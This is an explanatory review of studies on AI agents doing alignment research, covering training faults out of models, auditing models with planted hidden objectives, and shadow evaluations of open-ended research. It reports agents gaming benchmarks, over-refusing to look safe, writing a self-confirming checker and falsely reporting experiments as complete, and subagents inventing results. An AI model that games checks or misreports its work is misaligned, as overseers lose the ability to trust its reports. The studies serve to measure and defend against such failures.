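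The method tried on Sonnet 4 estimates how likely each of the teacher's labels is to be wrong, partly from which answer the untrained student leans towards, and corrects the labels to match. On the production data, the untrained model's leanings were too weak to correct much. Wen and colleagues suspect that they measured those leanings badly, since they only asked the model for a bare A or B, and a better way of asking might make the method work. But this failure has much the same cause as the one on code. In both cases the method relied on the student's existing leanings being useful, and they were useful in the setting where the agents developed the method but not in the new one.

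Computing a PGR requires the correct labels, which people will not have when they supervise a model that knows more than they do. Without them, they will not be able to tell a method that recovers 97% of the gap from one that recovers 23%. They would have to choose a method on problems that do have correct labels and rely on it to work on those that don't. The study's best evidence on whether that would work is its results on mathematics and code, which cover only two methods.

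Anthropic concedes that it chose a problem unusually well suited to automation, and says the result does not make current models general-purpose alignment scientists. It hopes that a weak-to-strong method that worked across many fields could later train AARs to judge fuzzier work, such as how well someone has scoped a research project. This would be very valuable because it would begin to supply the missing feedback on fuzzy tasks. But the method would have to transfer much further than from chat to code, and even the best method recovered less than half of the gap in that transfer.

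### Ten alignment failures

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, gave AARs a more practical task, which was to train a fault out of a model without damaging anything else, as a company would want to do after finding one. The study covers ten faults, including deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief), jailbreaks (complying with a harmful request in disguise) and prompt injection (obeying an instruction hidden in a document that the model is processing). For each fault, Chen et al. chose a small open model, with roughly two to seven billion parameters, that had plenty of room to improve.

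Each run begins with four agents surveying the published literature. Five AARs running Claude Opus 4.8 then work in parallel for up to 48 hours, and each of them repeats the same loop:

1. It reads the survey and a leaderboard of everything the team has tried, and picks a method.
2. It writes a short paper describing the method, before there are any results to explain.
3. A monitoring model reads the code and blocks any method that uses benchmark data or copies the behaviour of a stronger model.
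4. The AAR trains the target model for about half an hour on one GPU.
5. A separate program scores the trained model, and the AAR posts the result for the others.

The score for each benchmark resembles PGR. It is the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

share closed = (trained model's score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

An AAR tries to raise the geometric mean of these shares across three to five benchmarks. With shares of 80%, 80% and 10%, the ordinary average would be 57%, but the geometric mean is 40%. A method that makes no improvement on one of the benchmarks scores zero overall. This stops an AAR from scoring well with a method that does very well on one benchmark and ignores another.

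By this measure, the best methods closed 26% to 96% of the gap to a perfect score, depending on the fault, according to Anthropic's summary of the study.

Each of the ten faults also had a hidden benchmark that the AARs never saw, and on all ten the method at the top of the leaderboard beat the untrained model. Some of these benchmarks were fairly demanding tests. The one for prompt injection, for example, put the model in charge of tools, which the visible ones did not. The one for power seeking was much closer to the visible benchmarks, since it consisted of new games from the same collection of text adventures. Chen and colleagues also deliberately chose hidden benchmarks that test the same mechanism as the visible ones. The deception benchmarks, for example, all concern a model that lies under pressure, so success on them is weak evidence about a model that lies because someone told it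 to.

A further check used Petri, an open-source auditing tool in which one model invents a situation and talks with the target model, trying to bring out bad behaviour, and a judge model then scores the conversation. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was both auditor and judge, and rated the worst behaviour in each conversation from 1 (safest) to 10. The AARs' methods made the target model safer on almost every fault, in conversations of one, three and five turns. Petri is the cleanest test in the main experiments because it uses new situations and nobody used its scores to choose between methods.

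The gains also held when Chen and colleagues repeated the training on larger models, up to 4.7 times the size of the originals.

### Larger models and a stronger successor

In two other experiments, the AARs tried to reduce ten kinds of harmful behaviour at once in much larger open models, with 32 and 72 billion parameters. Twelve AARs worked on each model for a week. Here Petri supplied the score the AARs were trying to improve, so it no longer counts as an independent test. The average Petri rating fell from 6.20 to 4.92 on the smaller model and from 6.54 to 4.30 on the larger.

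A model can easily look safe by refusing more requests, including harmless ones, so the researchers rejected any method that significantly increased refusals of harmless requests. On the 32-billion-parameter model, this check accounted for 69 of the 73 rejections. The highest-scoring method was among those rejected, with a combined safety score of 48.0, while the best method that passed scored 21.6. Without the check, the search would have selected a model whose safety came largely from being less useful. The researchers could add the check beforehand because they had foreseen this shortcut, but they could not have done the same for a shortcut nobody had thought of.

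Chen and colleagues also tried an early version of the generation-by-generation plan. They gave Claude Sonnet 5 an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. The checkpoint had been through some initial alignment training but not most of Anthropic's usual process. Sonnet 5 could create training data but not invent new training methods. It tested more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best one used around 2,400 training examples and closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8.

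This is an impressive result for so little data, but Sonnet 5 was optimising the same Petri audit that produced the final figure, and the audit covered only the ten faults in question. The experiment does not show that Sonnet 5 could replace the rest of Anthropic's alignment training. Sonnet 5 also scored 156 on a general index of capability, against 158 for Opus 4.8, so the experiment tests a very small step between generations. The plan calls for small steps, though, so this is a fair first test of it.

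### The comparison with human researchers

The study's human baseline came from 28 researchers with an average of two and a half years in AI safety. They had up to eight hours for each idea and submitted 30 ideas, covering seven of the ten faults. The AARs' best method beat the best human idea on all seven.

The humans, however, had only one attempt. They wrote down a method, which the research team implemented, and could not revise it after seeing the score. On three of the seven faults, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the check on general capabilities. Because the score is a geometric mean, an otherwise good method scores zero if it fails on one benchmark, and a single round of feedback might have been enough to fix that. On the other four faults, the AARs needed an average of 8.6 hours of trial and error to beat the best human idea, so their first attempts were worse than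 that idea.

Anthropic's summary reports that the AARs closed 85% of the deception gap, compared with 20% for humans. The human figure is the average of six researchers' proposals, while the AAR figure averages the best of many methods from each of several runs. The summary also reports a much smaller lead, of about 20%, for the best AAR method over the best human proposal. For deception, the best human and AAR methods share a central idea, which is to train the model to give the same honest answer with or without pressure. The AAR added pairs of examples that differ only in whether a planted statement is true, so that the model learns to correct false statements rather than contradict everything it reads.

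Chen and colleagues see the comparison as support for a division of labour rather than as a direct contest. People would choose the benchmarks, AARs would find promising methods, and people would refine them. More surprisingly, when they started 30 new runs from the human ideas and compared them with 30 in which the AARs chose their own direction, the two groups did about equally well. On tasks where a score measures progress well, current models may gain little from an expert's initial suggestion.

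This doesn't mean that the AARs had original ideas. On sycophancy, 98% of their proposals used one published approach, which trains the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. Without internet access, the AARs closed 29.4% of the sycophancy gap when Chen and colleagues gave them a literature survey, and 20.7% without the survey. Each figure comes from a single run, so the difference may be chance, but it is consistent with models searching through techniques they recall or look up, as they seem to do in mathematics.

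Requiring more novelty had mixed results. In two runs, the researchers accepted only proposals that a judge model rated as surprising. The resulting methods matched or beat the ordinary ones on the benchmarks. Under Petri, the method against power seeking produced a much safer model than its ordinary counterpart did, but the method against sycophancy did worse than its counterpart and barely improved on the untrained model.

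### How much of the gain is real

The winning method in each run has the highest of about 150 noisy scores, so its score is probably too high. Suppose 150 methods all had a true score of 50% on a benchmark of 200 questions, and luck affected each of them independently. The best would score about 59% by chance alone. The actual bias should be smaller, because the methods' true scores differ and each measured score combines several benchmarks. The bias also cannot explain the gains on Petri, which was not used to choose the methods.

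Petri does suggest that the later stages of the search achieved less than the scores imply. For two faults, Chen and colleagues audited methods from different points on the leaderboard:

| Method's place on the leaderboard | Petri rating, deception | Petri rating, prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Bottom (1st percentile) | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
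| Around the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

Nearly all of the improvement in audit ratings came from reaching the middle of the leaderboard. Benchmark scores kept rising from there to the top, but on deception the top method did no better in the audit than the one in the middle. At the bottom, a method with a slightly positive benchmark score made the model more deceptive than before training. Chen and colleagues offer several explanations, including a limit to how safe such small models can become, but four methods for each of two faults are too few to decide between them. If the pattern holds generally, running the search for longer would mostly raise the scores rather than make the models safer.

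The training also made the models worse at following instructions, which the headline results understate. A method failed the capability check only if, on any of three tests, the trained model's 95% confidence interval fell entirely below the original model's interval. The tests covered general knowledge, school mathematics and following explicit instructions. The instruction-following test had only 200 questions, so the check could miss any drop smaller than about 11 to 13 percentage points. Instruction-following scores fell in all ten cases, and on five of the faults they fell by 9.5 to 12 points.

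Any one of those drops could be chance, but all ten going the same way almost certainly is not, since ten coin tosses come up all tails only about once in a thousand tries. Some of the runs started from the same model, so they are not fully independent, but this affects the conclusion only a little. Anthropic says in its summary that the AARs found fixes for all ten faults "without degrading capabilities". The study's appendix does not support that claim, because it describes the check as ruling out a collapse, not as certifying that capabilities are unchanged.

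The same thing happened in the week-long experiments, where both winning methods barely passed the check on refusals. A hard enough search seems to produce methods that do only as well on the checks as they need to. This can happen without anyone intending it, because if a small loss of instruction-following makes a safety score easier to raise, methods with that loss will tend to top the leaderboard.

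Results also depended heavily on searching against several benchmarks at once. One team of AARs, working on prompt injection with a single benchmark, closed 70.9% of the gap on it. On two other prompt injection benchmarks, the same method closed 2.0% of the gap on one and widened it by 11.9% on the other. Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment with jailbreaks, using three teams of eight AARs with a different benchmark each. All three teams improved on their own benchmark, but their winning methods made almost no difference, on average, on the benchmarks they had not seen. So the AARs did not learn to fix the underlying fault unless improving the score required it, and people had to choose a set of benchmarks that made this necessary.

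This limits the approach to faults that people already understand well enough to measure in several ways. A rare or newly discovered fault has no benchmarks, so the AARs would have no score to guide their search. The blog version of the study, by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, is titled *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The paper's title more fairly drops "Reliably" and adds "Well-characterized". Chen and colleagues also did not test whether the improvements persist after further training on other tasks, which a production model would normally go through.

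### A3

An earlier system needs less preparation from people because it builds its own tests. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) describes an agent that starts from a single example of bad behaviour and proposes variations that might trigger the same fault. The agent writes harmful and harmless requests for each variation and sets aside some kinds of variation for testing. It then trains the target model repeatedly, adjusting the mix of training data after each attempt.

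On the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5, A3 reduced the failure rate on a sycophancy benchmark from 68.0% to 42.0%, with almost no change on two tests of general knowledge and reasoning. Other researchers wrote that benchmark, so this is better evidence than a good score on A3's own tests. The improvement was much smaller on Llama 3.1, a model of similar size that lost its general abilities more easily during training. The agent had to use 85% of the training data to protect those abilities, and the sycophancy failure rate fell by only a little over two percentage points.

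Settings that worked on Qwen also harmed Llama. With a simple random mix of data, they reduced its score on a general knowledge test from 46% to 12%. Having an agent repeat the search on each new model is a sensible response, as long as the new model can be tested as safely and cheaply as the old one.

### Finding a planted flaw

An AAR that is trying to fix a known fault gets a score after each attempt, but an agent that audits a model for unknown faults does not. Researchers can still measure how well the auditing agent does by planting a flaw, keeping it secret from the agent, and comparing the agent's conclusion with the truth at the end. Auditing is a useful intermediate case because the researchers know the answer but the agent gets no feedback while it works.

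The standard version of this test comes from *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), which trained a model to exploit errors in the system that had rewarded it during training. Three of four human teams discovered this hidden objective. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, an agent with chat, data analysis and interpretability tools succeeded in 13% of its attempts. It tended to stick with an early hypothesis. When the researchers pooled findings from many copies of the agent, the success rate rose to 42%.

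*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) offers a broader test. It has 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering users, opposing AI regulation or being secretly loyal to a country, and each trained further not to confess. The auditor was an agent running Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, and was told that there was something to find. It had ten guesses and succeeded if any of them was right.

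| Test | Auditor | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden objective | One agent with several tools | 13% |
| Hidden objective | Many agents, findings pooled | 42% |
| AuditBench | Haiku 4.5, chat only | 35.5% |
| AuditBench | Haiku 4.5, with summaries of Petri audits | 30.9% |
| AuditBench | Haiku 4.5, with the best tool tested | 58.0% |

The best tool used a helper model to write many opening passages, which the target then continued as plain text, outside the chat format in which it had learned to keep quiet. Its success rates were above 80% on models that had learned their behaviour from written descriptions. It helped much less with models that had learned from example conversations, and hardly at all when those models had also been through the stronger training against confessing. Real misaligned behaviour may not resemble behaviour learned in either way, so it is hard to know how well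 the tool would work in practice.

Sheshadri and colleagues also found that some tools that revealed useful clues when tested alone did not help the agent succeed. The agent used them too little, could not separate the clues from the noise, or failed to turn the clues into the right hypothesis. It could carry out the steps of an investigation, which is a crisp task, but was poor at interpreting what it found, which is a fuzzy one. A larger model might be better at this, but the experiment used only one auditor, so it does not show how quickly the problem shrinks as models improve.

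A simpler explanation for Petri's poor results here is that its standard scenarios mostly give the target an opportunity for serious sabotage, so they often miss milder habits. When Chen and colleagues used Petri, they wrote instructions for each fault they were interested in. A low Petri rating is therefore evidence about the faults someone tested for, and much weaker evidence about the rest.

Newer tools try to read a model's hidden behaviour more directly. An introspection adapter is a small add-on that trains a model to describe what its earlier training taught it. Data Party THU's *How Introspection Adapters Enable LLMs to Self‑Report Hidden Behaviors* reports a 59% success rate on AuditBench, about the same as the best tool in the original study. A natural language autoencoder translates a model's internal activations into ordinary text. Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* describes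 a test on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that had dozens of odd habits, such as adding chocolate to every recipe, all driven by a hidden motivation. MindStudio's *Anthropic's NLA Auditor Experiment* reports that the auditor succeeded 12–15% of the time with the autoencoder and under 3% without it.

Those last figures are lower than the 42% from pooled agents, but the auditor had a harder task. According to the paper in the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's interpretability journal, the auditor succeeded without the data that had made the model misaligned, which earlier agents had needed. An outside auditor would rarely have that data, and even a developer who has it may not know which part caused the misalignment.

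All of these rates probably overstate the agents' auditing ability in one respect. An agent that knows a model has a flaw, and may guess ten times, never has to decide whether a model is fine. In a real audit, somebody has to make that decision, and a list of ten suspicions would leave them most of the work.

An auditing agent's success also depends on the kind of flaw. *How to train your model organism* (October 2026) tested an agent on models with planted biases in a clinical setting. The agent found racial bias more often than gender bias, and gender bias more often than age bias. When it had no access to the model's internals, its success correlated strongly (0.79) with how often the model put its bias into words. Such an agent is therefore most likely to catch models that reveal their flaws in what they write, which a scheming model would try to avoid.

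## Can models answer open research questions?

Many questions in safety research have no known answer, unlike audits for planted flaws. Someone who asks whether a model's character has separate, measurable parts must decide what would count as a part, which experiments would answer the question, and when to give up on an approach. Most research benchmarks leave out these decisions because they need a fixed score.

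### Shadow evaluations

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) test agents on the central questions of unpublished papers, so the agents cannot have memorised the findings or look them up. In each test, called a shadow evaluation, an agent works on the question without seeing the paper. The paper's authors, who have already spent months on the same question, then grade the result as they would a conference submission.

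The study used two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026, a leading machine learning conference. One is an alignment paper on the personas of language models, meaning a model's stable patterns of character. Its question was whether researchers can break a persona down into traits, measure them, and control them by changing the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Personas matter for safety partly because they affect how readily a model cheats during training.

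The other paper concerns TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables of data when given some labelled examples. Its accuracy can drop without warning when new data differ from those examples. The question was how to build a detector that raises an alarm when a shift in the data makes the predictions worse, but not when the shift is harmless. The detector had to work without the correct answers for the new data and exploit something particular to this kind of model.

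Both agents ran Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, an open-source harness. Each had six days, $3,000 of credit for model calls, further credit for GPUs, its own virtual computer and web access. Each agent could delegate work to subagents and check its remaining time and money at any point. It could also get criticism from three outside AI reviewing tools and from a subagent that saw only the finished paper and the conference's review form. The original authors wrote the questions and helped set the budgets, but gave no hints about promising approaches.

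People intervened three times, to fix a bug in the harness, to extend the deadline from five days to six, and to ask for a more readable rewrite of the papers.

### What the agents produced

| Criterion | Personas | TabPFN |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 out of 4 | 1 out of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Significance | 2 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Originality | 3 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
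| Overall | 2 out of 6 (reject) | 1 out of 6 (strong reject) |
| Grader's confidence | 4 out of 5 | 5 out of 5 |

The engineering went much better than these scores suggest. The agents surveyed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and produced typeset papers. When four rented GPU machines kept crashing because of a missing system directory, the TabPFN agent found the cause and fixed it. Before the runs, nine of the eleven coauthors who answered the question expected an agent to get stuck in a loop of errors it could not resolve. This happened only with the harness bug, which people patched. The coauthors' median estimate of the chance of a weak accept or better was 30%.

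The TabPFN agent tested several signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no internal signal could beat methods that ignore the model's workings. Viet Nguyen, the author who graded the paper, agreed from his own experience that the signals it tried do not work. But he called it "a huge leap" to conclude from those few failures that no internal signal could succeed.

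The agent also proposed a detector that used only the model's predictions. Its AUROC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.76 on artificial shifts but only 0.60 on real ones, so a test on artificial shifts alone would have made the detector look considerably better than it was. Nguyen added that the method was either an existing one or part of another.

The persona agent trained models towards five traits: formal, cheerful, verbose, cautious and technical. It measured each trait mainly by counting words from a list typical of that trait. David Africa of the UK AI Security Institute, who graded this paper, called the measure weak and potentially circular. A model trained on cheerful text will use more cheerful words whether or not anything deeper has changed. Late in the run, the agent compared its approach with a rival that steers a model's activations instead of its weights, giving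 both the same training budget, and the result overturned the paper's main claim.

Both graders thought the agents' opening hypotheses were reasonable and close to their own early ideas. Africa was also interested in an agent's result on emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow set of harmful responses makes it misbehave much more broadly. The agent found that training on the misaligned style alone did not have this effect.

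Even this result, the most interesting alignment finding of the run, is doubtful and may reveal little about alignment. Africa suspected that the agent failed to produce emergent misalignment largely because its training sets were small and home-made. The agent's own reviewing subagent wrote, in a related objection, that training on a harmless tone and then finding no harmful action is "close to definitional".

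### Five recurring failures

From the logs, Kirgis and colleagues identified five failures that kept recurring:

| Failure | Episode |
|---|---|
| Poor judgement of what publishable research requires | The persona agent planned 42 hours of exploration covering three methods. After a quick test of the first looked promising, it stopped exploring at five hours and ignored the other two. |
| Uncreative response to problems | The TabPFN agent took its draft through ten rounds of AI review. Each round ended in a weak reject, and it mostly added qualifications. |
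| Failure to backtrack | The TabPFN agent rejected six approaches in its first 14 hours. It had more than 100 hours left, but never changed its overall approach again. |
| Poor awareness of resources | One agent declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after another rejection. Both agents spent less than half of their model credit. |
| Instruction drift | Both papers broke the nine-page limit, and only one agent used its prepaid review from the best outside tool. |

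NeurIPS would have rejected both papers without review for breaking the page limit alone, but that is a minor fault that a simple check could prevent. The agents' poor judgement and failure to backtrack were more serious, and each made the other worse. The agents started with their most ambitious ideas, tested them on small or artificial data, dropped them when the tests failed, and moved on to less ambitious ones. A weak test often misses a real effect. If six good ideas each had a 30% chance of passing such a test, all six would fail about 12% of the time. An agent that drops every idea that fails one weak test will therefore tend to end up with whatever is easiest to defend, which in the TabPFN case was a negative result.

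The coauthors disagree about whether the cause was a lack of creativity, poor judgement, or agents becoming locked into their early conclusions. If it was the last of these, the agents might do better with a harness that forced them to start again with an empty memory. They could have started afresh themselves by handing the question to a new subagent, but they rarely did. Kirgis and colleagues suspect that several more weeks would not have led the agents to a positive result, though they did not test this. More reasoning did help somewhat. In pilot runs with reasoning switched off, the agents wrote worse and only skimmed the literature.

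Claude Fable 5, a newer model, showed the same faults when the team asked it to improve the harness using logs from the pilot runs. It made broad changes based on a single example, and none of them seemed to address the main problems.

### Criticism without a change of course

The reviewing subagent gave the agents good warning that their papers were weak. It never recommended acceptance across fifteen rounds of revision, and it found many of the same faults as the human graders. Africa complained that the five traits looked hand-picked, and the subagent had already called them hand-picked and "the friendliest possible case". Nguyen objected to inferring impossibility from a few failures, and the subagent had already written that failing with six hand-designed statistics did not show that no advantage exists.

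However, the subagent was too lenient. It mostly gave weak rejects to papers that the experts rejected outright. It also listed the fatal problems among many small ones, and the agents treated them all as about equally important. The outside tools also disagreed with each other. The most lenient, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, recommended accepting early drafts. Both agents gave that verdict too much weight and cited it in their final reports.

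When a criticism challenged the basis of the study, the agents usually narrowed the claim or added a caveat. This answers the criticism as worded and takes much less work than designing a new experiment that may also fail. After enough rounds of this, the paper's claims are so limited that few of them are wrong. Nguyen commended the TabPFN paper for its honesty about its limitations but gave it the lowest possible score.

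Kirgis and colleagues suggest that models may be better at judging research than at doing it. If so, developers could use those judgements as a training signal, which would supply some of the missing feedback on fuzzy tasks. But both papers the models reviewed were bad, and a fair test would need to include good ones to show whether the models can tell the difference or just reject everything.

### A second model and the study's limits

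The team repeated the TabPFN experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own harness, to check that the results were not specific to Opus 4.8 or OpenClaw. Like the original agent, Sol ran experiments too small to support its conclusions and made no novel contribution. It mismanaged its budget in the opposite way, spending the whole $3,000 in just over two days and leaving nearly 100 hours unused. It began to scale up a candidate solution only after spending most of the money. But Sol found and used a dataset with a real shift, which the original agent had used only for a few late checks. It also registered its hypotheses in advance and reported a negative result.

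The repeat covered only one of the two questions, and Kirgis and colleagues describe its faults without giving a score from the paper's author. The repeat is still useful because harnesses can greatly affect performance, as they did for Astra on ARC-AGI-3. OpenClaw's bug had forced 14 restarts in the TabPFN run and five in the persona run, and the agent lost some of its context each time. The two papers had similar faults despite the different number of restarts, and Sol had them too in a harness made for it, so the bug is probably not the main explanation.

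The graders' possible bias is a more awkward problem. Both graders knew that an AI had written the papers, had already chosen their own approaches to the questions, and are coauthors of the evaluation. Africa commented that the agent's paper missed the point of his own, though he said he would leave this out of a formal review. An independent reviewer would not hold that against the agent's paper. Some members of the core team also disclose that they are publicly sceptical that AI will soon improve itself without human help. However, most of the criticisms are specific enough for other experts to check, and the agents' own reviewer made several of them without knowing what the original authors had done.

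Two machine learning papers are also a narrow sample of research. Both questions called for a new idea, but much alignment work extends existing studies in small ways, and the agents might do better at that. The task also required a paper, so the agents could not report that they had failed to find an answer. This may have pushed the TabPFN agent towards its overconfident negative result.

### Newer models on open scientific problems

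Kirgis and colleagues plan further shadow evaluations with newer models. The closest comparable test so far comes from other sciences. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026, *Into the Unknown*) gave nine agents 15 open problems in fields such as quantum computing, plasma physics and materials science. Ten scientists, nearly all with ties to US national laboratories, each proposed follow-ups to their own papers and listed the conditions a good follow-up would have to meet. About half of the problems were exploratory, with no single number to improve. The agents saw all the conditions, had no time limit, and got up to five rounds to continue unfinished work.

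An AI judge then checked each paper, its code and its logs against the conditions, which cover integrity (whether the agent did what it reports), completeness, and whether the work meets the scientist's standard. None of the 135 papers met every condition, and 114 failed on integrity.

| Model | Integrity conditions met | Research conditions met | Papers meeting every integrity condition |
|---|---|---|---|
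| GPT-6 Astra | 97.8% | 83.6% | 11 of 15 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 90.4% | 80.0% | 4 of 15 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 88.7% | 74.9% | 6 of 15 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 66.5% | 71.0% | 0 of 15 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 59.5% | 66.8% | 0 of 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 65.3% | 60.2% | 0 of 15 |

The score of zero is partly due to strict marking. A paper failed if it missed a single condition, and 128 of the 135 lacked a required file or record, such as a plan dated before the experiments. Only 83 missed the scientific targets. With a pass mark of 90%, Astra met the scientist's standard on four of its 15 problems. The main results include no human attempts, so it is hard to say how many papers by working scientists would pass.

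Another weakness in the marking is that GPT-6 Astra, which came first, was also the judge, so part of its lead may come from marking its own work generously.

Astra, Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did much better than Opus 4.8, the model in the shadow evaluations. Opus 5.5 met 80% of the research conditions, compared with 60% for Opus 4.8. Opus 5 and Fable 5 improved less. Both met somewhat more of the research conditions than Opus 4.8, but on integrity Fable 5 scored barely higher than Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 scored lower. This supports an objection from Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026), in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, that a limitation measured on one model is evidence about that model on that date. The rejections of July 2026 are therefore weak evidence about what Astra or Opus 5.5 would do with the same two questions.

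The kinds of failure have changed less than the scores. Lee and colleagues inspected the logs of 64 runs by hand. In 58 of them, the agent accepted a weak check as proof that its work was complete or correct. In 34, it recognised that it had missed a requirement but reported the shortfall or settled for a poorer solution rather than meeting it. In 21, it replaced required work with something smaller or easier.

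For example, Claude Fable 5 planned to test four families of mathematical functions at two settings, but its program scheduled them at only one. The model then wrote a checker that took its list of expected experiments from the same program, so the checker could not detect the omission. It reported that 41 of 41 experiments were complete, although four from the original plan had never run, and the model relied on this result in later reviews. This could have happened without any intention to deceive.

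Longer runs did not produce better work either. The agents with the longest runs were among the weakest, and when Lee and colleagues compared the same agent's attempts at different problems, they found no clear relation between time spent and quality.

Kirgis and colleagues found no significant reward hacking in their runs, whereas the judge in the later study found false claims of completed work in nine of Opus 4.8's 15 papers. The studies' different rules may explain much of this contrast. Kirgis and colleagues looked for deliberate misrepresentation. They had also told the main agent to double-check its subagents, and it caught five results that subagents had invented or misreported. Without that instruction, some of these results might have reached the final papers.

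### Choosing what to study

In both studies, people gave the agents their questions. A safety researcher who works independently also has to choose which experiments are worth doing. Kanke (2026), in *rTaste*, tested this with six models, including Astra and Opus 5.5. The models read seven recent papers on language processing and proposed five small experiments per paper, working once as a single researcher and once as a team. Before any experiment ran, they ranked the five and stated how likely each was to pass a threshold they had set themselves. Other agents then attempted all of the experiments, with up to 45 minutes on one GPU, and three AI auditors judged the results.

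Two of the three auditor models, Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, had also searched the literature beforehand to judge which experiments were new. By the combined judgements, 194 of the 415 experiments were sound, valuable and new, but only 73 of those also went beyond the original paper in a non-obvious way. On one paper, the four larger models all began with the same check of a correctness argument, whether they worked as single researchers or as teams.

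The rankings were less useful than the proposals. An agent's first choice matched the auditors' favourite more often than a random pick would have, but Kanke could not show that it was any better than the experiment the agent had written down first. The agent's forecasts beat a simple base rate. But even though the agent had read the code and literature, its forecasts were not measurably more accurate than those of a fresh copy of the same model that saw only the paper and the five proposals.

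With only seven papers, the study could have missed a modest skill at ranking. Models also made the value judgements, and they may share the agents' preferences. Still, the study gives a developer who wants to run only one experiment in five little evidence for letting the agent choose which one.

In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*, Fujimura (2026) gave the agent even more freedom. People set only a broad area, applying a new technology to a societal problem. In each run, an agent running GPT-6.1 Sol wrote 15 to 17 candidate questions, chose one, did the study on a laptop and wrote a paper. The chosen questions concerned topics such as small wetlands, tree cover and crop diversity. Fujimura reports all five runs that followed the final version of the procedure, which avoids the common problem of reporting only successes.

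Two models from other families, Gemini 4 Argon and Muse Wonder, reviewed the finished papers. On a scale of 1 to 5, they gave average marks of 4.4 and 3.8 for correctness, but only 3.0 and 2.2 for novelty. Nineteen of the 20 reviews described the main answer as partly predictable from the study's setup. They rated the papers at or near workshop level, which is a lower bar than a main conference. No person graded the papers, and none of the topics was AI research, so the marks are only loosely comparable with the experts' scores in the shadow evaluations. In both cases, though, the execution was better than the choice of what to study.

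These agents did respond to criticism. In one run, the research agent claimed in its draft that using satellite data produced a gain, although a planned control with shuffled data had shown changes just as large. After a reviewing agent pointed this out, the research agent rewrote its main result to say it had not established a gain. Across the five runs, the agents adopted all 40 of the reviewer's findings at least in part.

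An earlier round of criticism, before the main experiments, changed how the agents measured things but never which question they pursued. This is partly because the agents had instructions not to choose a question based on the critic's rankings. Four of the five papers also used the same recent kind of satellite data, even though no run had access to the others. The agents seem to have chosen topics with good public data and known answers, which is sensible for finishing a paper but would leave much of alignment research unaddressed.

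### AI-written papers under peer review

Some developers have submitted AI-written papers to ordinary peer review, in which reviewers do not know who wrote them. Sakana's AI system, The AI Scientist-v2, produced three papers for a workshop at ICLR 2025, a leading machine learning conference. One scored above the acceptance threshold, and Sakana withdrew it, as agreed beforehand. The company Intology reports that its system Zochi had a paper accepted to the main proceedings of ACL 2025, a leading conference on language processing. People helped prepare that manuscript and answer the reviewers.

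These results are more favourable than the shadow evaluations, even though they came from older models. Kirgis and colleagues give good reasons to put little weight on these results. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS had two separate committees review the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if they had been reviewed again. A reviewer with a few hours and no special knowledge of the question may also miss faults that an author of the original study would notice.

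Selection makes acceptances even harder to interpret. AI-written papers are cheap to produce, so a developer can submit several and report only the successes. If a weak paper had a one in five chance of acceptance, submitting three would give about an even chance of at least one acceptance. Sakana disclosed that it submitted three papers, but people had first picked the most promising ones, as Fujimura points out.

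AI-written research is also outgrowing the supply of reviewers. Gusev and Bernal Neira gave groups of coding agents a field or topic and access to the literature, but no scientific ideas, and told them to make useful progress. Within weeks the agents had written many notes, papers and formal proofs in optimisation theory and the physical sciences. Gusev and Bernal Neira found no major scientific error in the part they had checked, and a computer verified several of the proofs. They conclude that agents can already do a large part of routine theoretical research in fields like theirs.

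The results may be right, but the researchers estimate that a full review would take months, and they do not claim that everything is correct or new. The work was also mostly theoretical, and proofs and calculations are easier to verify than a claim about a model's character. An alignment team with results like these would face a large backlog of checking before it could safely use much of them.

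### The laboratories' own figures

AI companies report much more success with agents in their own research. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic says that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. The figure covers work that Claude leads under human supervision, which Anthropic labels AL4. Anthropic acknowledges that it used its own models to rate the work. Errors in those ratings could distort the reported share, and also the trend if the models judged later work by a different standard.

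In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI says that by its own measurements it has reached the goal of an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, with people directing the work and setting the priorities. This definition leaves out most of what made the agents fail in the shadow evaluations, where the task was open-ended and nobody redirected them when they went wrong.

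People also still help a good deal with shorter tasks. Help Net Security, in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (September 2026), reports that over half of agents' successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed human intervention. Agents therefore completed less than half of the successful tasks alone, and the share is even lower once failed tasks are counted. If 70% of all the tasks had succeeded, for example, agents would have completed fewer than 35% alone.

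Some of the companies' claims are even less detailed. At the launch of GPT-5.6 Sol in July, OpenAI said the model had helped train a smaller one, Luna, and saved its researchers several weeks. Kirgis and colleagues note that OpenAI's 81-page account of the models' capabilities and safety does not mention this.

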